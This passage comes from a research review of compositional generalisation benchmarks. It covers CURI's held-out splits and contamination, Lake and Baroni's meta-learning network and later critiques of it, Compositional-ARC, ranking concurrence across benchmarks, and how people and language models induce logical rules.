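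The check is weaker than it looks because the models were given the correct rule in both versions and only had to classify pictures, so remembering the rule wouldn't have helped. Memory would matter when a model has to find the rule itself, but the researchers didn't invert that task. Even if they had, a model that remembered "triangles against quadrilaterals" could swap the two. New pictures for an old rule wouldn't rule out memory either, so the best check is a rule that nobody has published.

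Failures can be more informative than correct answers. In puzzle 75, the triangle is on the concave side of an arc. The models had done about as well as people, or better, on earlier puzzles about concave shapes and about triangles, but they couldn't propose the rule that combined them. Memorisation can't produce this pattern, whereas a correct answer would have left open whether the model combined two ideas or remembered the puzzle.

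### What "held out" means after pretraining

When a network is trained only on CURI episodes, researchers have a list of every concept it trained on, so they know that a held-out concept such as "purple" never appeared in a training rule. A vision-language model has already processed the word "purple" in many captions, and probably "purple" together with "rubber" as well. Excluding purple concepts from its examples or fine-tuning doesn't undo that earlier training.

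The compositionality gap is also less meaningful for a pretrained model, because nobody can list the concepts the model already knows. Researchers could still calculate the weak oracle's score, but a model that beat it might have already known the concept. The strong oracle is still a useful reference point, because it measures how well an ideal learner can do with the evidence in the support set.

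A pretrained model may also have learned about the benchmark itself. Vedantam and colleagues published the whole grammar, the held-out colours and several sample episodes with their answers.

A test is still useful when the model has been pretrained. People also come to CURI knowing what purple, rubber and "all" mean, so a pretrained model is in some ways a fairer match for them than a network trained from scratch. But a pretrained model's score measures how well it uses familiar words to find a rule from a few examples. It doesn't show that the model can extend its abilities beyond its training, which the splits were meant to test.

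We found no test of a 2025 or 2026 model on CURI. The closest results are from Wüst and colleagues, who tested GPT-5 on CLEVR-Hans3. It was 65.0% accurate on its own with high reasoning effort. With their program search, it scored 68.3% without reasoning and 70.0% with low reasoning effort. These results come from a single run on three tasks, and in another experiment the same search scored 86.1% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a much smaller model. We can therefore conclude very little from differences of a few points, and we can't infer how any of these models would do on CURI's splits.

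### Restoring a controlled test

The simplest precaution is to generate new concepts. Vedantam and colleagues published enough detail for others to sample the grammar again and discard every program that gives the same labels as a published concept on a large set of scenes. The new concepts would be longer on average, because the first two million samples probably included most of the short ones that pass the filters. A fair comparison would have to match the two sets for length and rarity.

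New concepts rule out memorised answers, but their parts are still familiar to a pretrained model. "All objects are purple and exactly two are cubes" may appear nowhere on the web, yet its words and the way they combine are common. Such a concept tests whether the model can find a new rule made of known parts. It doesn't test how the model handles a part it has never used in a rule, which the colour-binding split does test for a network trained from scratch.

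Benchmark builders could also control the parts by inventing an operation. For example, a scene could fit "red zib cube" if it has exactly twice as many red objects as cubes. The model would learn "zib" from episodes that apply it to red, metal and several other properties, but never to purple. The test would then ask for "purple zib sphere". The model knows purple, but it has seen "zib" only in the builders' episodes, so they know exactly which combinations are new. The meta-learned sequence tasks use the same kind of control by changing what words mean from one episode to the next. The model could still translate "zib" into "twice as many", so the test measures whether it can extend a newly learned operation to a new property, not whether it can discover doubling.

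Researchers can also measure how much a split withholds from a particular model. They would fine-tune two copies of the model on CURI episodes, one with the purple concepts and one without, and test both on new purple concepts. If the two copies did equally well, pretraining had already supplied what the missing episodes would have taught, and the split would not test extrapolation for that model. If the second copy did much worse, the difference would show how much the model still depended on fine-tuning with purple concepts.

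## Whether high scores show that rules were learned

Changing what words mean from one episode to the next keeps a learner from relying on remembered answers, and presenting the examples as plain text removes any difficulty with pictures. A high score on such a task should therefore be good evidence that the learner works out rules from examples. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) used such a task to argue that a standard network can combine newly learned words as systematically as people do. But later tests by other researchers found that the network's accuracy depends heavily on how closely the test phrases resemble the ones it practised.

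### Invented words and a hidden grammar

The learner sees 14 phrases made of invented words, each with a row of coloured circles as its meaning, and must produce the circles for ten new phrases. A hidden list of rules, called an interpretation grammar, determines every meaning. The table shows the grammar Lake and Baroni used to test people. In it, $u$ stands for a single colour word, $x$ stands for a string of one or more words, and square brackets mean "the circles for".

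| Rule | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| dax, wif, lug and zup each have one colour | Names a colour | "dax" is red, "wif" is green, "lug" is blue |
| $u$ fep → $[u][u][u]$ | Repeats a colour three times | "dax fep" is red red red |
| $u_1$ blicket $u_2$ → $[u_1][u_2][u_1]$ | Alternates two colours | "wif blicket dax" is green red green |
| $x_1$ kiki $x_2$ → $[x_2][x_1]$ | Swaps the two sides | "dax kiki lug" is blue red |

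To interpret "wif blicket dax kiki lug fep", a learner has to start with "kiki", because the other two functions accept only single words. The output of the right-hand side, "lug fep", comes first and is three blue circles. The left-hand side, "wif blicket dax", gives green red green, so the answer is blue blue blue green red green.

Lake and Baroni tested 25 people, who learned the functions one at a time with the examples in view. Their answers were exactly right 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the answer was longer than any in the examples. In about a quarter of the errors, people gave each word exactly one circle, as if "fep" were another colour. In 23.3% of the errors on phrases with "kiki", they kept the original order, so "dax kiki lug" became red blue.

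### Training on many grammars

The training method is called meta-learning for compositionality (MLC). It uses a small standard transformer with about 1.4 million parameters and works as follows:

1. A generator draws a random grammar with four colour words and three functions. Each function takes one or two arguments and arranges them in a random pattern, with repeats allowed.
2. The generator samples 14 study examples and ten queries from the grammar. No phrase or answer is longer than eight symbols.
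3. The network receives a query and all 14 examples as a single sequence, and training adjusts its weights towards the right answer. It also has to reproduce the answers to the study examples.
4. The next episode uses a different grammar.

Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on 100,000 grammars and then froze its weights. The transformer can attend to every word of every support example while it produces an answer, whereas a prototypical network reduces the whole support set to two averages.

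The network from the best of ten training runs got every query in the human task right when it gave its most probable answer. The same architecture, trained in the ordinary way on the 14 study examples alone, got none right in any of ten runs. Lake and Baroni had excluded the human-task grammar from training under any assignment of words and colours, so the perfect score was on a new set of rules, though it covered only one grammar and ten queries.

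When they sampled the network's answers in proportion to their probability, 82.4% were correct, close to the 80.7% for people. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had replaced the correct answer with a human-like error in 20% of the training queries. They chose that proportion to fit human accuracy, so the network had learned to be right about as often as people are.

The network also tended to do worse on the queries that people found harder, which its overall proportion of errors doesn't determine. Its accuracy on the ten queries correlated with people's at 0.79. But one-to-one translations made up 56.3% of the network's errors and only 24.4% of people's. A symbolic model that knew the correct grammar and made the same kinds of human-like error predicted people's answers about as well as the network did. We therefore can't tell from the human data on this task whether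 the network has anything like the symbolic model's rules.

In a second task, people guessed the meanings of seven phrases without any examples. The network predicted their guesses much better than the symbolic model did, but the network had trained on other people's answers to the same task.

### How new the test grammars are

Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, retrained the transformer and examined what its accuracy can show. They distinguish three levels of evidence, from weakest to strongest:

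- **Benchmark evidence** is accuracy on held-out items that the same generator produced.
- **Behavioural evidence** comes from changing the phrases or rules in controlled ways and checking whether the learner still applies what the examples demonstrate.
- **Grammar-level evidence** requires recovering an explicit grammar from the network's internal computations and showing that it accounts for the answers.

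Their experiments cover the first two levels. Behavioural tests can show that a learner doesn't apply a rule consistently, but passing them can't prove that it has the rule, since a different mechanism might give the same answers. Work at the third level has only begun. Willkomm and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Tang, Lake and Jazayeri that traced how a transformer handles a single function, which is much less than a whole grammar.

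The retrained transformer got 95.2% of 2,000 new queries right. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, got 87.8%. The queries came from the 200 validation grammars that Lake and Baroni set aside. They counted a grammar as new if no training grammar contained the same rules in any order, so two grammars count as different even if the only difference is whether "fep" or "lug" doubles a colour.

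Willkomm and colleagues replaced the names with placeholders and compared only the forms of the rules. In 178 of the 200 grammars, the combination of three function rules had already occurred in training. Another 21 combined familiar rules in a new way, and one contained a new rule. Woydt and colleagues had earlier counted 179 reused combinations.

Most of the 95.2% therefore shows that the network can work out which new word plays which familiar role. This is an achievement, because the roles change in every episode and the network can infer them only from the examples. But a network could do this by recognising a practised pattern and filling in the new words, even if it couldn't work out an unfamiliar rule. Comparing accuracy on the 178 familiar combinations with accuracy on the other 22 would show how much the overlap matters, although 22 grammars would give only a rough estimate.

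The average also hides large differences between queries. When the outermost function takes a string on each side, as "kiki" does, the transformer's accuracy is 74.0% and the LSTM's is 48.9%. Such queries are a minority, since the four types on which both networks exceed 90% make up 74.2% of the total.

Woydt and colleagues found revealing errors in individual episodes. In the worst episode, one word doubles whatever precedes it and another triples it. The doubling word appears in only one example, where a colour followed by both words gives six circles. Other examples show that the tripling word gives three, so the other word must double. The network often tripled instead, and only 41% of its sampled answers in this episode were right.

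A network trained to make human-like mistakes can be expected to make some errors when its answers are sampled. The version trained this way gets 95.7% of validation queries right with its most probable answers but 83.8% with sampled ones. That training doesn't explain the scores on this episode, however, because all five networks that Willkomm and colleagues tested got between 37% and 42% on it, including one trained only on correct answers.

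Woydt and colleagues blame the fact that the network answers in one pass. They argue that a learner should propose a rule, check it against the examples and revise it if it fails. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, can do this. The criticism therefore applies more to networks trained to answer in one pass than to neural networks in general.

### Longer phrases and more examples

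The first behavioural tests stay within the limits of training. As phrases grow from two words to eight, the transformer's accuracy falls from 98.4% to 64.5% and the LSTM's from 98.5% to 10.5%. Both networks still reproduce at least 99% of the study examples.

The longest phrases in training had eight words. About 69% of the training queries had two to four words, and only 8% had six or more. The transformer's accuracy drops to 16.3% on nine-word phrases and is below 1% on longer ones. It also almost never produces more than eight circles. Even when Willkomm and colleagues supplied the first eight circles of a longer answer, the transformer ended the answer there with a probability of at least 98%.

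The collapse beyond eight words is expected from Lake and Baroni's own results, but the decline before that point is harder to reconcile with a learner that applies rules. This earlier decline remains when the grammar and examples stay the same and only the query gets longer.

Part of the decline is unrelated to function rules, though, because accuracy also falls on longer phrases that contain only colour words, where the learner just lists the colours in order. A network may have learned the right rule but lose track of its position in the phrase while applying it. Fodor and Pylyshyn similarly argued that people who struggle with long sentences still know the rules.

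Comparing phrases of equal length is more informative. Willkomm and colleagues tested a rule that, like "kiki", swaps its two arguments, using only seven-word phrases. The transformer was right 74% to 78% of the time when one argument was a single word, and 36% to 51% when both had several words. The rule and the phrase length were the same in both cases, but single-word arguments are much more common in training.

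Extra examples can also lower accuracy. The transformer trained with 14 examples per episode, and when it received 40, its accuracy on new queries fell to 2%. An ideal learner would not get worse with more evidence, but the transformer receives the examples as part of its input, so 40 examples make a sequence far longer than any in training. It reproduced only 4% of the study examples themselves. The drop therefore reflects the narrow training conditions more than whether the model learned rules. The LSTM, which also stores the examples in a separate memory, stayed between 80% and 83%.

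### Changing the form of a rule

Willkomm and colleagues also inserted unfamiliar rules into otherwise ordinary grammars. In one condition, a function took two single words and arranged them in a pattern of seven circles. Each pattern had appeared in training, but only with functions that accept longer strings. The transformer was right 95% of the time, compared with 96% for patterns it had been trained on with single words.

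In other conditions, they changed one property that all the training rules shared:

- The function word came first or last, although in training it always followed the first argument.
- The function took three arguments, although training had only one or two.
- The function ignored one of its arguments, although every training rule used all of them.

The study examples demonstrated these rules just as often, but the two networks answered between 13% and 45% of new queries correctly. In some conditions, the transformer reproduced only 68% or 69% of the relevant study examples, so we can't tell from those cases whether it would have extended a rule it had grasped. Its accuracy on new queries was also low in conditions where it reproduced more than 90% of the study examples.

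The clearest case is a colour word that means two colours. Suppose "dax" means blue yellow, and the examples show it only inside longer phrases. The examples together imply its meaning, and both networks reproduce all of them. When the query is "dax" alone, the networks answer with a single circle. In training, every colour word had exactly one colour, and the networks never gave a two-colour answer to such a query.

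These failures fit Lake and Baroni's statement that the method doesn't extend to forms of generalisation that the network hasn't practised. The 95% success is also less impressive than "new pairings of familiar parts" suggests. When the arguments are single words, a rule that accepts only single words produces the same examples as a rule that accepts strings, and the network had practised the second kind. Willkomm and colleagues point out that only the hidden grammar is new. The contrast between the conditions shows that the network succeeds when the examples look like those it has practised, but not that it can join the parts of two rules.

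### Two rules in one phrase

The strongest evidence against rule learning comes from phrases that contain two familiar functions. One function, $f$, swaps its two sides as "kiki" does, and the other, $g$, keeps them in order. When both could apply, the function that comes earlier in the grammar's list applies first. The table shows one worked query for a grammar that lists $f$ first, where zup means yellow.

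| Question | Phrase | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inner part | dax $f$ wif $g$ lug | green blue red |
| Outer part, with the inner result filled in | wif lug dax $f$ zup | yellow green blue red |
| Whole | dax $f$ wif $g$ lug $f$ zup | yellow green blue red |

$f$ applies first in the whole phrase, so "zup" moves to the front. $f$ also applies before $g$ in the rest of the phrase, so "wif $g$ lug" comes before "dax".

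The transformer answered both parts correctly in 98.8% of cases, but it got no whole phrase of this kind right. With $g$ first in the list and the pattern $g$, $f$, $g$, it got both parts right every time and the whole phrase right 2.6% of the time. When all three functions in a phrase of the same length were $f$, it made no mistakes. In the first kind of phrase, 80.5% of its answers would have been correct if $g$ had also been $f$. For the query in the table, that answer would be yellow blue green red, a complete reversal.

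Willkomm and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for this failure. The transformer reproduced every study example, so it could read them. The phrases were within the training lengths, and both functions had familiar forms. The researchers also listed every possible grammar that matched the examples and confirmed that all gave the same answer to each query. The network that Lake and Baroni trained without human-like errors failed in the same way, so those errors aren't the cause. The LSTM provides no further evidence, because it got both parts right in only 6.9% and 17.1% of cases.

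A learner that had worked out both functions and their order should be able to answer the whole phrase if it can answer the parts. The transformer's typical error is also consistent, unlike a slip in a long list, because the model applies one function throughout.

Two features of the set-up weaken the conclusion a little. Phrases with three functions were within the limits of training but unusual, since 76.5% of training queries had at most one function. The network also had to answer in one pass. The outer question supplies the result of the inner one, which a person could write down before going on, but the network had to compute both steps internally. It may therefore have learned each function without learning to chain them in this way. Even so, a high score on the benchmark doesn't show that it can chain them.

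### The claim that Lake and Baroni made

Lake and Baroni qualified their result more carefully than much of the later discussion suggests. They conclude that meta-learning succeeds when a new episode is like the training episodes but won't by itself extend a network beyond them, and they leave productivity to future work. On SCAN, a benchmark that translates commands such as "walk twice" into actions, their method had an error rate of at most 0.22% on new combinations of words but 100% on the test of longer sequences.

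They also set out to match people, including their mistakes. People got about one answer in five wrong on the original task, and nobody knows how they would do on the unfamiliar rules or the two-function phrases. If most people also reversed the whole phrase, the transformer's failure would make it more human-like. Willkomm and colleagues acknowledge this and say their results don't refute the use of such networks as models of human learning.

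Other work on human-like learning supports that use. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes a network that learned from many tasks and then handled combinations of colours and animals that its examples had left out. Like people, it did better when the examples came in blocks than when they were mixed.

But the criticism is stronger against Lake and Baroni's other claim, that they had successfully addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Meeting that challenge requires a training method that reliably produces systematic networks. Their method produces a network that correctly interprets each step of a phrase but not the whole phrase, which is close to the sort of gap Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. This is a failure of systematicity, which Lake and Baroni claimed, rather than productivity, which they set aside.

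Willkomm and colleagues summarise a 2021 paper by Mitchell, Finn and Manning as reporting that meta-learned sequence models tend to fit the distribution of training tasks instead of acquiring a general preference for compositional solutions. Goodale and Mascarenhas also argued in 2026 that the challenge still stands, partly because the network fails on longer outputs.

Lake defended the general approach in a 2025 paper with Kazuki Irie, which proposed "incentives and practice" as a way to overcome several classic weaknesses of neural networks. The paper appeared before the two-function results, so it doesn't address them. Willkomm and colleagues suggest testing the proposal directly by training on a wider range of grammars and seeing whether the failure disappears or only moves to phrases that are still unpractised. The case for learned rules would be much stronger if the failure disappeared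 for phrases well outside the practised range, but if it moved every time, practice would only be teaching more individual patterns.

### The same training method on grid puzzles

In Compositional-ARC, Mondorf and colleagues apply the same method to the grid puzzles described earlier. A learner sees changes to a figure one at a time and in pairs, and then has to combine three changes. A figure can move, rotate, reflect, grow or change colour.

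Five changes give ten possible sets of three. Mondorf and colleagues hold out two of these sets for testing, so a network might train on moving, rotating and reflecting, then be tested on moving, rotating and growing. Every pair of changes belongs to three of the ten sets, so the network still sees each pair in training and only the sets of three are new at test. This separates training from testing more strictly than Lake and Baroni's validation grammars do, since most of those reuse an entire combination of rule forms from training.

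The table gives the percentage of grids that match the answer in every cell. In the easier version of the task, the learner sees three examples of the combination it has to apply.

| Solver | Three examples of the full combination | Twelve examples of single changes and pairs |
|---|---|---|
| MLC transformer (5.7 million parameters) | 99.9 | 78.3 |
| Language model specialised for such puzzles (8 billion parameters) | 95.7 | 0.7 |
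| The same model, trained further on the test episodes' study examples | not tested | 78.2 |
| o3-mini | 64.0 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.1 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o | 22.3 | 1.0 |

The general language models date from 2024 and early 2025, and o3-mini ran at its lowest reasoning effort, so their scores don't indicate how well current models would do. Comparing the two columns is still useful, because the specialised model could copy a demonstrated combination almost perfectly but could almost never build one from its parts until it had trained on the study examples of the test episodes.

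The score depends considerably on which sets are held out. Across four splits, the MLC transformer averaged 86.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.0 points. On a larger version of the dataset, with more directions and colours, it scored 88.1%.

Solvers with nearly equal scores also make different errors. After its extra training, the specialised model applied only two of the three changes in 72% of its errors. The MLC transformer did this in 9% of its errors, and in 71% it drew a figure of the right colour but the wrong shape. The omitted changes suggest that the specialised model had learned only the pairs. The MLC transformer's errors are harder to interpret, because a wrong shape could come from a wrong rule or from poor drawing.

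Mondorf and colleagues then removed parts of the training set-up. The transformer's average fell from 86.7% to 75.3% without examples of single changes, and to 21.0% without examples of pairs. Willkomm and colleagues see this as the same dependence on practised compositions that they found with words. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that joining three single changes is harder than adding one change to a pair.

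Another possible explanation is that examples of paired changes contain information that examples of single changes lack. Suppose a figure grows to the left and rotates clockwise. If it grows first, the new cells end up on top. If it rotates first, they end up on the left. An example of the pair reveals the order, but examples of each change alone don't. A learner without the pairs would have to pick up a fixed order from earlier episodes, if there was one. Checking whether the remaining examples determine the answer, as Willkomm and colleagues did for their grammars, would show how much of the drop comes from missing evidence. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the 21.0% average has a standard deviation of 19.1 points over the four splits.

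### Which of these tests would work on CURI

The simplest test to transfer to CURI is counting reused forms, which requires no new training. Researchers could replace each property value in CURI's programs with a placeholder, so that "all objects are blue" and "all objects are green" have the same form, and then count how many test concepts in each split have a form that also occurs in training. The number is probably large for the random split, because swapping one colour for another makes a new concept without changing its form. Scoring familiar and unfamiliar forms separately would show whether a network does more than put new values into forms it has seen in training.

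Researchers could also use the support scenes as queries, which is like asking the transformer to reproduce its study examples. A prototypical network can fail this test. For "blue or spherical, but not both", the network in the earlier example gives every scene a probability of 50%, including the support scenes, whose labels it was given. A network that can't recover the labels of its own support set has not represented the concept, so its errors on new scenes are weak evidence about how well it generalises.

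Scores by concept length would also be easy to compute. CURI's complexity split tests concepts longer than those in training, but the decline Willkomm and colleagues found began at lengths well within the training range. Short concepts are more common in CURI's episodes, as short phrases are in Lake and Baroni's, so an average score could hide the same decline.

The test of parts and wholes needs more adaptation. In the word task, one set of examples determines the meaning of each function and of their combination, but a CURI episode has only one hidden concept, so each part needs its own episode. For "only blue spheres", researchers could build one episode for "only blue objects", one for "only spheres" and one for the combination. The query scenes for the combination would have to include blue cubes and red spheres, since a learner that had learned only one part would get one of these wrong.

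Researchers would also have to choose support sets that leave no reasonable doubt about the target concept, because many CURI episodes are ambiguous by design. They could use the strong oracle to keep only the episodes in which it assigns nearly all of the probability to the target. If a network did well on each property alone but badly on their combination in these episodes, neither ambiguity nor trouble with the individual properties could explain the failure.

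Grammar-level evidence is easy to get only for learners that answer by running a written rule, as Pix2Code does. The networks that Vedantam and colleagues trained to write out the concept don't use what they write to classify scenes. Running the written program on the query scenes would show whether its labels at least match the network's.

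## Agreement with other benchmarks and with people

Researchers can also check what a benchmark measures by comparing its results with those of other tests and of people. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. A test should rank people in much the same order as other tests of that ability, and in a different order from tests of other abilities. If a test of musical memory ranks children exactly as a reading test does, both may mostly measure how well children follow instructions.

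*Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (2021) turned the first expectation into a number for machine learning, called concurrence. It measures how similarly two benchmarks rank a set of learners. One version uses Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of learners:

$$
\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way} - \text{pairs ranked in opposite ways}}{\text{all pairs}}
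$$

Identical rankings give a tau of 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. For example, four learners make six pairs, so two benchmarks that rank one pair differently have a tau of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. As a rough guide, the paper counts anything above 0.8 as high.

### Four language datasets

*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023) measured concurrence between tests of composition in language, using four datasets in which a model translates one sequence into another. SCAN turns commands into actions, COGS turns English sentences into logical formulas, and GeoQuery and Spider turn questions into database queries. The examples in SCAN and COGS were generated by rules, while people wrote those in GeoQuery and Spider.

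The researchers divided data between training and test in eight ways, such as holding out long examples. Not every dataset had every kind of division, and there were 18 splits in total. On each split they trained six kinds of model: BART and T5, which were pretrained on large amounts of text; a transformer and two LSTMs, which started from scratch; and Neural-BTG, which had an architecture designed for composition.

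| Rankings compared | Average tau |
|---|---|
| The same split, with different random seeds | 0.76 |
| Any two different splits | 0.22 |
| Two splits of datasets that people wrote | 0.54 |
| Two splits of rule-generated datasets | 0.22 |
| One split of each kind | 0.19 |
| The same dataset, divided in different ways | 0.38 |
| Different datasets, divided in the same way | 0.32 |
| Length splits of different datasets | 0.16 |

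Six models make 15 pairs, so an average concurrence of 0.22 means that two splits typically agree on about nine pairs and disagree on six. Even retraining the same models on the same split gives only 0.76, so Sun and colleagues lowered the bar for high concurrence to 0.7. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits passed it. They conclude that the datasets rank models inconsistently, and that the choice of data affects the ranking more than the type of composition a split is meant to test. The first conclusion has strong support, but the second rests partly on the small difference between 0.38 and 0.32.

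High agreement is also ambiguous. In five of the ten pairs that passed, one of the two splits was random and required no special composition, so the agreement probably reflects how good the models are at the task in general.

Some of the disagreement may come from scores near zero. On the SCAN split that tests a newly added command, T5 got 95.0% right and the other five models got 0.4% or less, so the order of those five is mostly noise. Sun and colleagues checked whether difficulty explained their results and found almost no correlation (0.026) between concurrence and the average score on a pair of splits. But T5 alone raises the average on this split to 16%, so their check could miss cases where most models score near zero.

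Replacing some of the words with meaningless strings sharply reduced the accuracy of the pretrained models but not that of the models trained from scratch, and the rankings changed again. A pretrained model's score on these tests therefore depends partly on whether the words appeared in its pretraining data. The word "purple" causes the same problem in CURI's colour-binding split.

Each of these datasets has one fixed language that a model learns in training, so none of them tests few-shot concept learning, where a model must work out a new rule from a support set. The results show that two tests with the same name, such as "length generalisation", can rank models differently. They don't show how far CURI would agree with the Bongard benchmarks.

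### What a comparison of concept benchmarks would need

No comparable study of few-shot concept benchmarks seems to exist. The nearest visual comparison is in *AgentVQA* (2026), a benchmark for the kinds of visual understanding that AI agents need. Its Spearman's correlation, another measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.67 with MMMU-Pro (general visual reasoning), 0.59 with GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) and 0.44 with ChartQA-Pro (charts), based on small samples of 150 to 250 questions each. Agreement was much closer with the physical track of SpatialWorld, an interactive benchmark. Across 12 models, its correlation with AgentVQA's spatial planning section, which targets the same skill, was 0.895. Visual tests in different formats can therefore agree when they share a skill.

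Details of presentation can also change a ranking. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which compares model rankings across 56 benchmarks, checked some of its rankings against those of HELM, an earlier evaluation project. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but 0.25 on four others that required free-form answers to match a label exactly, probably because HELM's prompts included worked examples and the new ones did not. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) reports that, for questions about marked points in a picture, the design of the markers and even the amount of image compression changed the order of the models.

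A study of concept benchmarks would therefore have to use the same prompts, image settings and training budget for all learners. It would need at least a dozen learners, because with only six, swapping two adjacent learners in a ranking changes Kendall's tau by 0.13. It would also have to run each learner on every test several times to measure how consistent each test's results are.

The choice of tests matters as much. Some pairs of tests should present the same concepts in different formats, as CURI does with images and schemas, and others should present different concepts in the same format. If rankings agreed more between tests that share a format than between tests that share concepts, the tests would mostly be measuring perception. The study should also include a test of familiar concepts, so that researchers can separate skill at composition from general ability.

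### CURI's two scores compared

Vedantam and colleagues published both mAP and balanced accuracy for ten networks, which allows a small comparison of how the two scores rank them. Tau between the rankings is 0.69 for all ten networks and 0.43 without the three sound networks. Those three learned so little that they come last on both scores, which makes the rankings look more alike than they are. The table shows scores for the other seven, averaged over the nine splits with hard negatives.

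| Network | mAP | Rank | Balanced accuracy | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema, relation network | 49.61 | 1 | 84.10 | 1 |
| Schema, transformer | 46.94 | 2 | 83.59 | 4 |
| Schema, average pooling | 45.94 | 3 | 83.39 | 6 |
| Image, transformer | 44.82 | 4 | 83.71 | 2 |
| Image, relation network | 43.72 | 5 | 83.43 | 5 |
| Image, average pooling | 42.57 | 6 | 83.61 | 3 |
| Image, concatenation | 39.57 | 7 | 82.49 | 7 |

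Both scores rank the same network first and the same network last, but they order six of the 21 pairs of networks differently. These disagreements don't mean much because the accuracies are so close, with the top six networks within about 0.7 points of each other. If the runs on different splits are independent, the average accuracies have standard deviations of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points, and the accuracies in each of the six pairs differ by no more than the sum of the two networks' standard deviations.

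Within individual splits, accuracy and mAP give opposite orders for 37 of the 189 pairs of networks. The differences in both scores exceed the combined standard deviations in only three of the 37, and three more are exactly at that limit. In all six cases, an image network has the higher accuracy and a schema network the higher mAP. On the concepts used in training, for example, the image transformer has 88.2% accuracy against 87.9% for the schema relation network, but 61.5% mAP against 63.9%. With three training runs per network and so many comparisons, a few such cases could arise by chance, but their consistent direction suggests a small real difference between the image and schema formats.

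The choice of score thus rarely reverses a clear result. The larger problem is that accuracy hardly separates the seven networks, which span 1.6 points in accuracy and 10 points in mAP.

The ranking of the networks changes far more between splits than between the two scores. When the eight image and schema networks, including the schema network that concatenates its vectors, are ranked by mAP, the rankings on long concepts and on logical words are similar, with a tau of 0.71. The rankings on counting and on colour and position are negatively correlated, with a tau of about −0.6. The image transformer comes first on colour and position, though by less than the spread between runs, and last on counting, by clearly more than the spread.

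If the splits measure different abilities, as their names suggest, this is not a flaw in them. But it means that CURI's overall average doesn't measure a single ability to compose, and a network's rank on that average depends on how many splits of each kind the benchmark includes.

### People learning invented words

CURI's grammar follows *The Logical Primitives of Thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2016), a study of which basic operations people use to build concepts. Researchers usually assume a list of such operations. Piantadosi and colleagues instead compared how well a Bayesian model of learning predicted people's learning curves when given different lists.

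Participants learned an invented adjective such as "wudsy" from 25 sets of one to five objects, which varied in size, colour and shape. For each set, they selected the objects they thought were wudsy and then saw the correct answers. They saw about 75 objects in total. Of the 112 rules, 34 can be stated with "and", "or", "not" and similar words, as in "blue or small, but not both". The remaining 78 depend on the other objects in the set, as in "the only medium-sized object".

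By the last quarter of the objects, people were right 93.2% of the time on the first kind of rule and 79.2% on the second. The learning curves also show when people changed their minds, since accuracy sometimes fell suddenly at an object that contradicted the best guess up to that point.

These results can't serve as a human score for CURI. People labelled single objects and had about 75 labelled examples, with feedback along the way, whereas a CURI learner labels whole scenes and gets about 25 labelled examples at once. The experiment also didn't reveal what rules people had in mind. When Piantadosi and colleagues asked participants to describe their rules, the descriptions were generally much less specific than the rules participants seemed to be applying.

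### Language models on the same rules

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, tested ten language models on the same 112 rules, with the objects described in text, such as "medium blue rectangle". They also ran a version in which GPT-4 had to state its rule before labelling each new set. The Bayesian model in the table starts with a list of logical operations and comes from the same line of work as the human experiment. The figures are percentages, and accuracy is measured on the last quarter of the objects.

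| Learner | Accuracy, rules without quantifiers | Accuracy, rules with quantifiers | Final rule matches the true one, without quantifiers | Final rule matches, with quantifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.2 | 79.2 | not known | not known |
| Gemma 7B | 96.9 | 78.4 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4, labels only | 98.7 | 73.7 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4, stating its rule | 93.4 | 68.7 | 44.1 | 0 |
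| Bayesian model | 99.4 | 88.1 | 82.4 | 22.7 |

GPT-4 and Gemma are old models, so the figures don't show what current ones can do, but the gap between accuracy and stated rules is still informative. On rules without quantifiers, GPT-4 labelled objects as well as people did but ended with the right rule less than half the time. It tended to combine features of the positive examples. For "the only blue object in the set", it gave "small blue rectangle or triangle", which fits 82% of the labels. A rule counted as right if it fitted all the labels in the list, so GPT-4 may have found the true rule even less often than the table suggests.

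GPT-4 could be making up its stated rules afterwards. To check this, Loo and colleagues converted the rules into code and compared the code's labels with the model's own. The labels matched on about 96% of objects, so the stated rules describe GPT-4's behaviour well. Its labels were often right even when its rule was wrong, because an inaccurate rule can still fit most objects.

Loo and colleagues suggest that people, too, may approximate rules like "the only blue object" with longer combinations of simple features, but nobody knows whether they do. If they do, people, a language model and a Bayesian program search could reach the same accuracy on a concept benchmark in three different ways.

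#### Being right and being human-like

The researchers then adjusted about 2% of Gemma's parameters so that its probability of answering "True" for each object matched the share of people who gave that answer. On new lists of objects, the adjusted model explained 84.8% of the variation in people's answers, more than the Bayesian model did. A version trained on the correct labels was more accurate, at 92.7% in the last quarter, but explained only 57.6% of the variation.

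The first test used new lists of objects but the same 112 rules, so Loo and colleagues left 20 rules out of the training and tested the model on them. The model matched people about as well as before. But the held-out rules were built from familiar parts. For example, one was "circle or not blue, but not both", and the training rules included "circle or blue, but not both".

Two further rules depended on which colour was in the majority or minority, an idea that none of the 112 rules used. On these, the adjusted model behaved almost exactly as it had before adjustment. Although two rules are a small sample, this resembles the pattern in CURI, where a network's performance drops a little on new combinations and much more when a word is missing.

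### How people compose shapes

In *The Logical Primitives of Thought* and in CURI, concepts are built from properties and logical words. Zhou, Feinman and Lake (2024), in *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning*, studied concepts built from shapes. They showed people a few "alien figures", each made of one to three simple shapes, and asked which new figures belonged to the same kind. Some kinds required fixed parts in a fixed arrangement, as a bicycle does. Others allowed parts to combine freely or required the same part twice, whichever part that was. People saw only positive examples, which usually fitted several rules.

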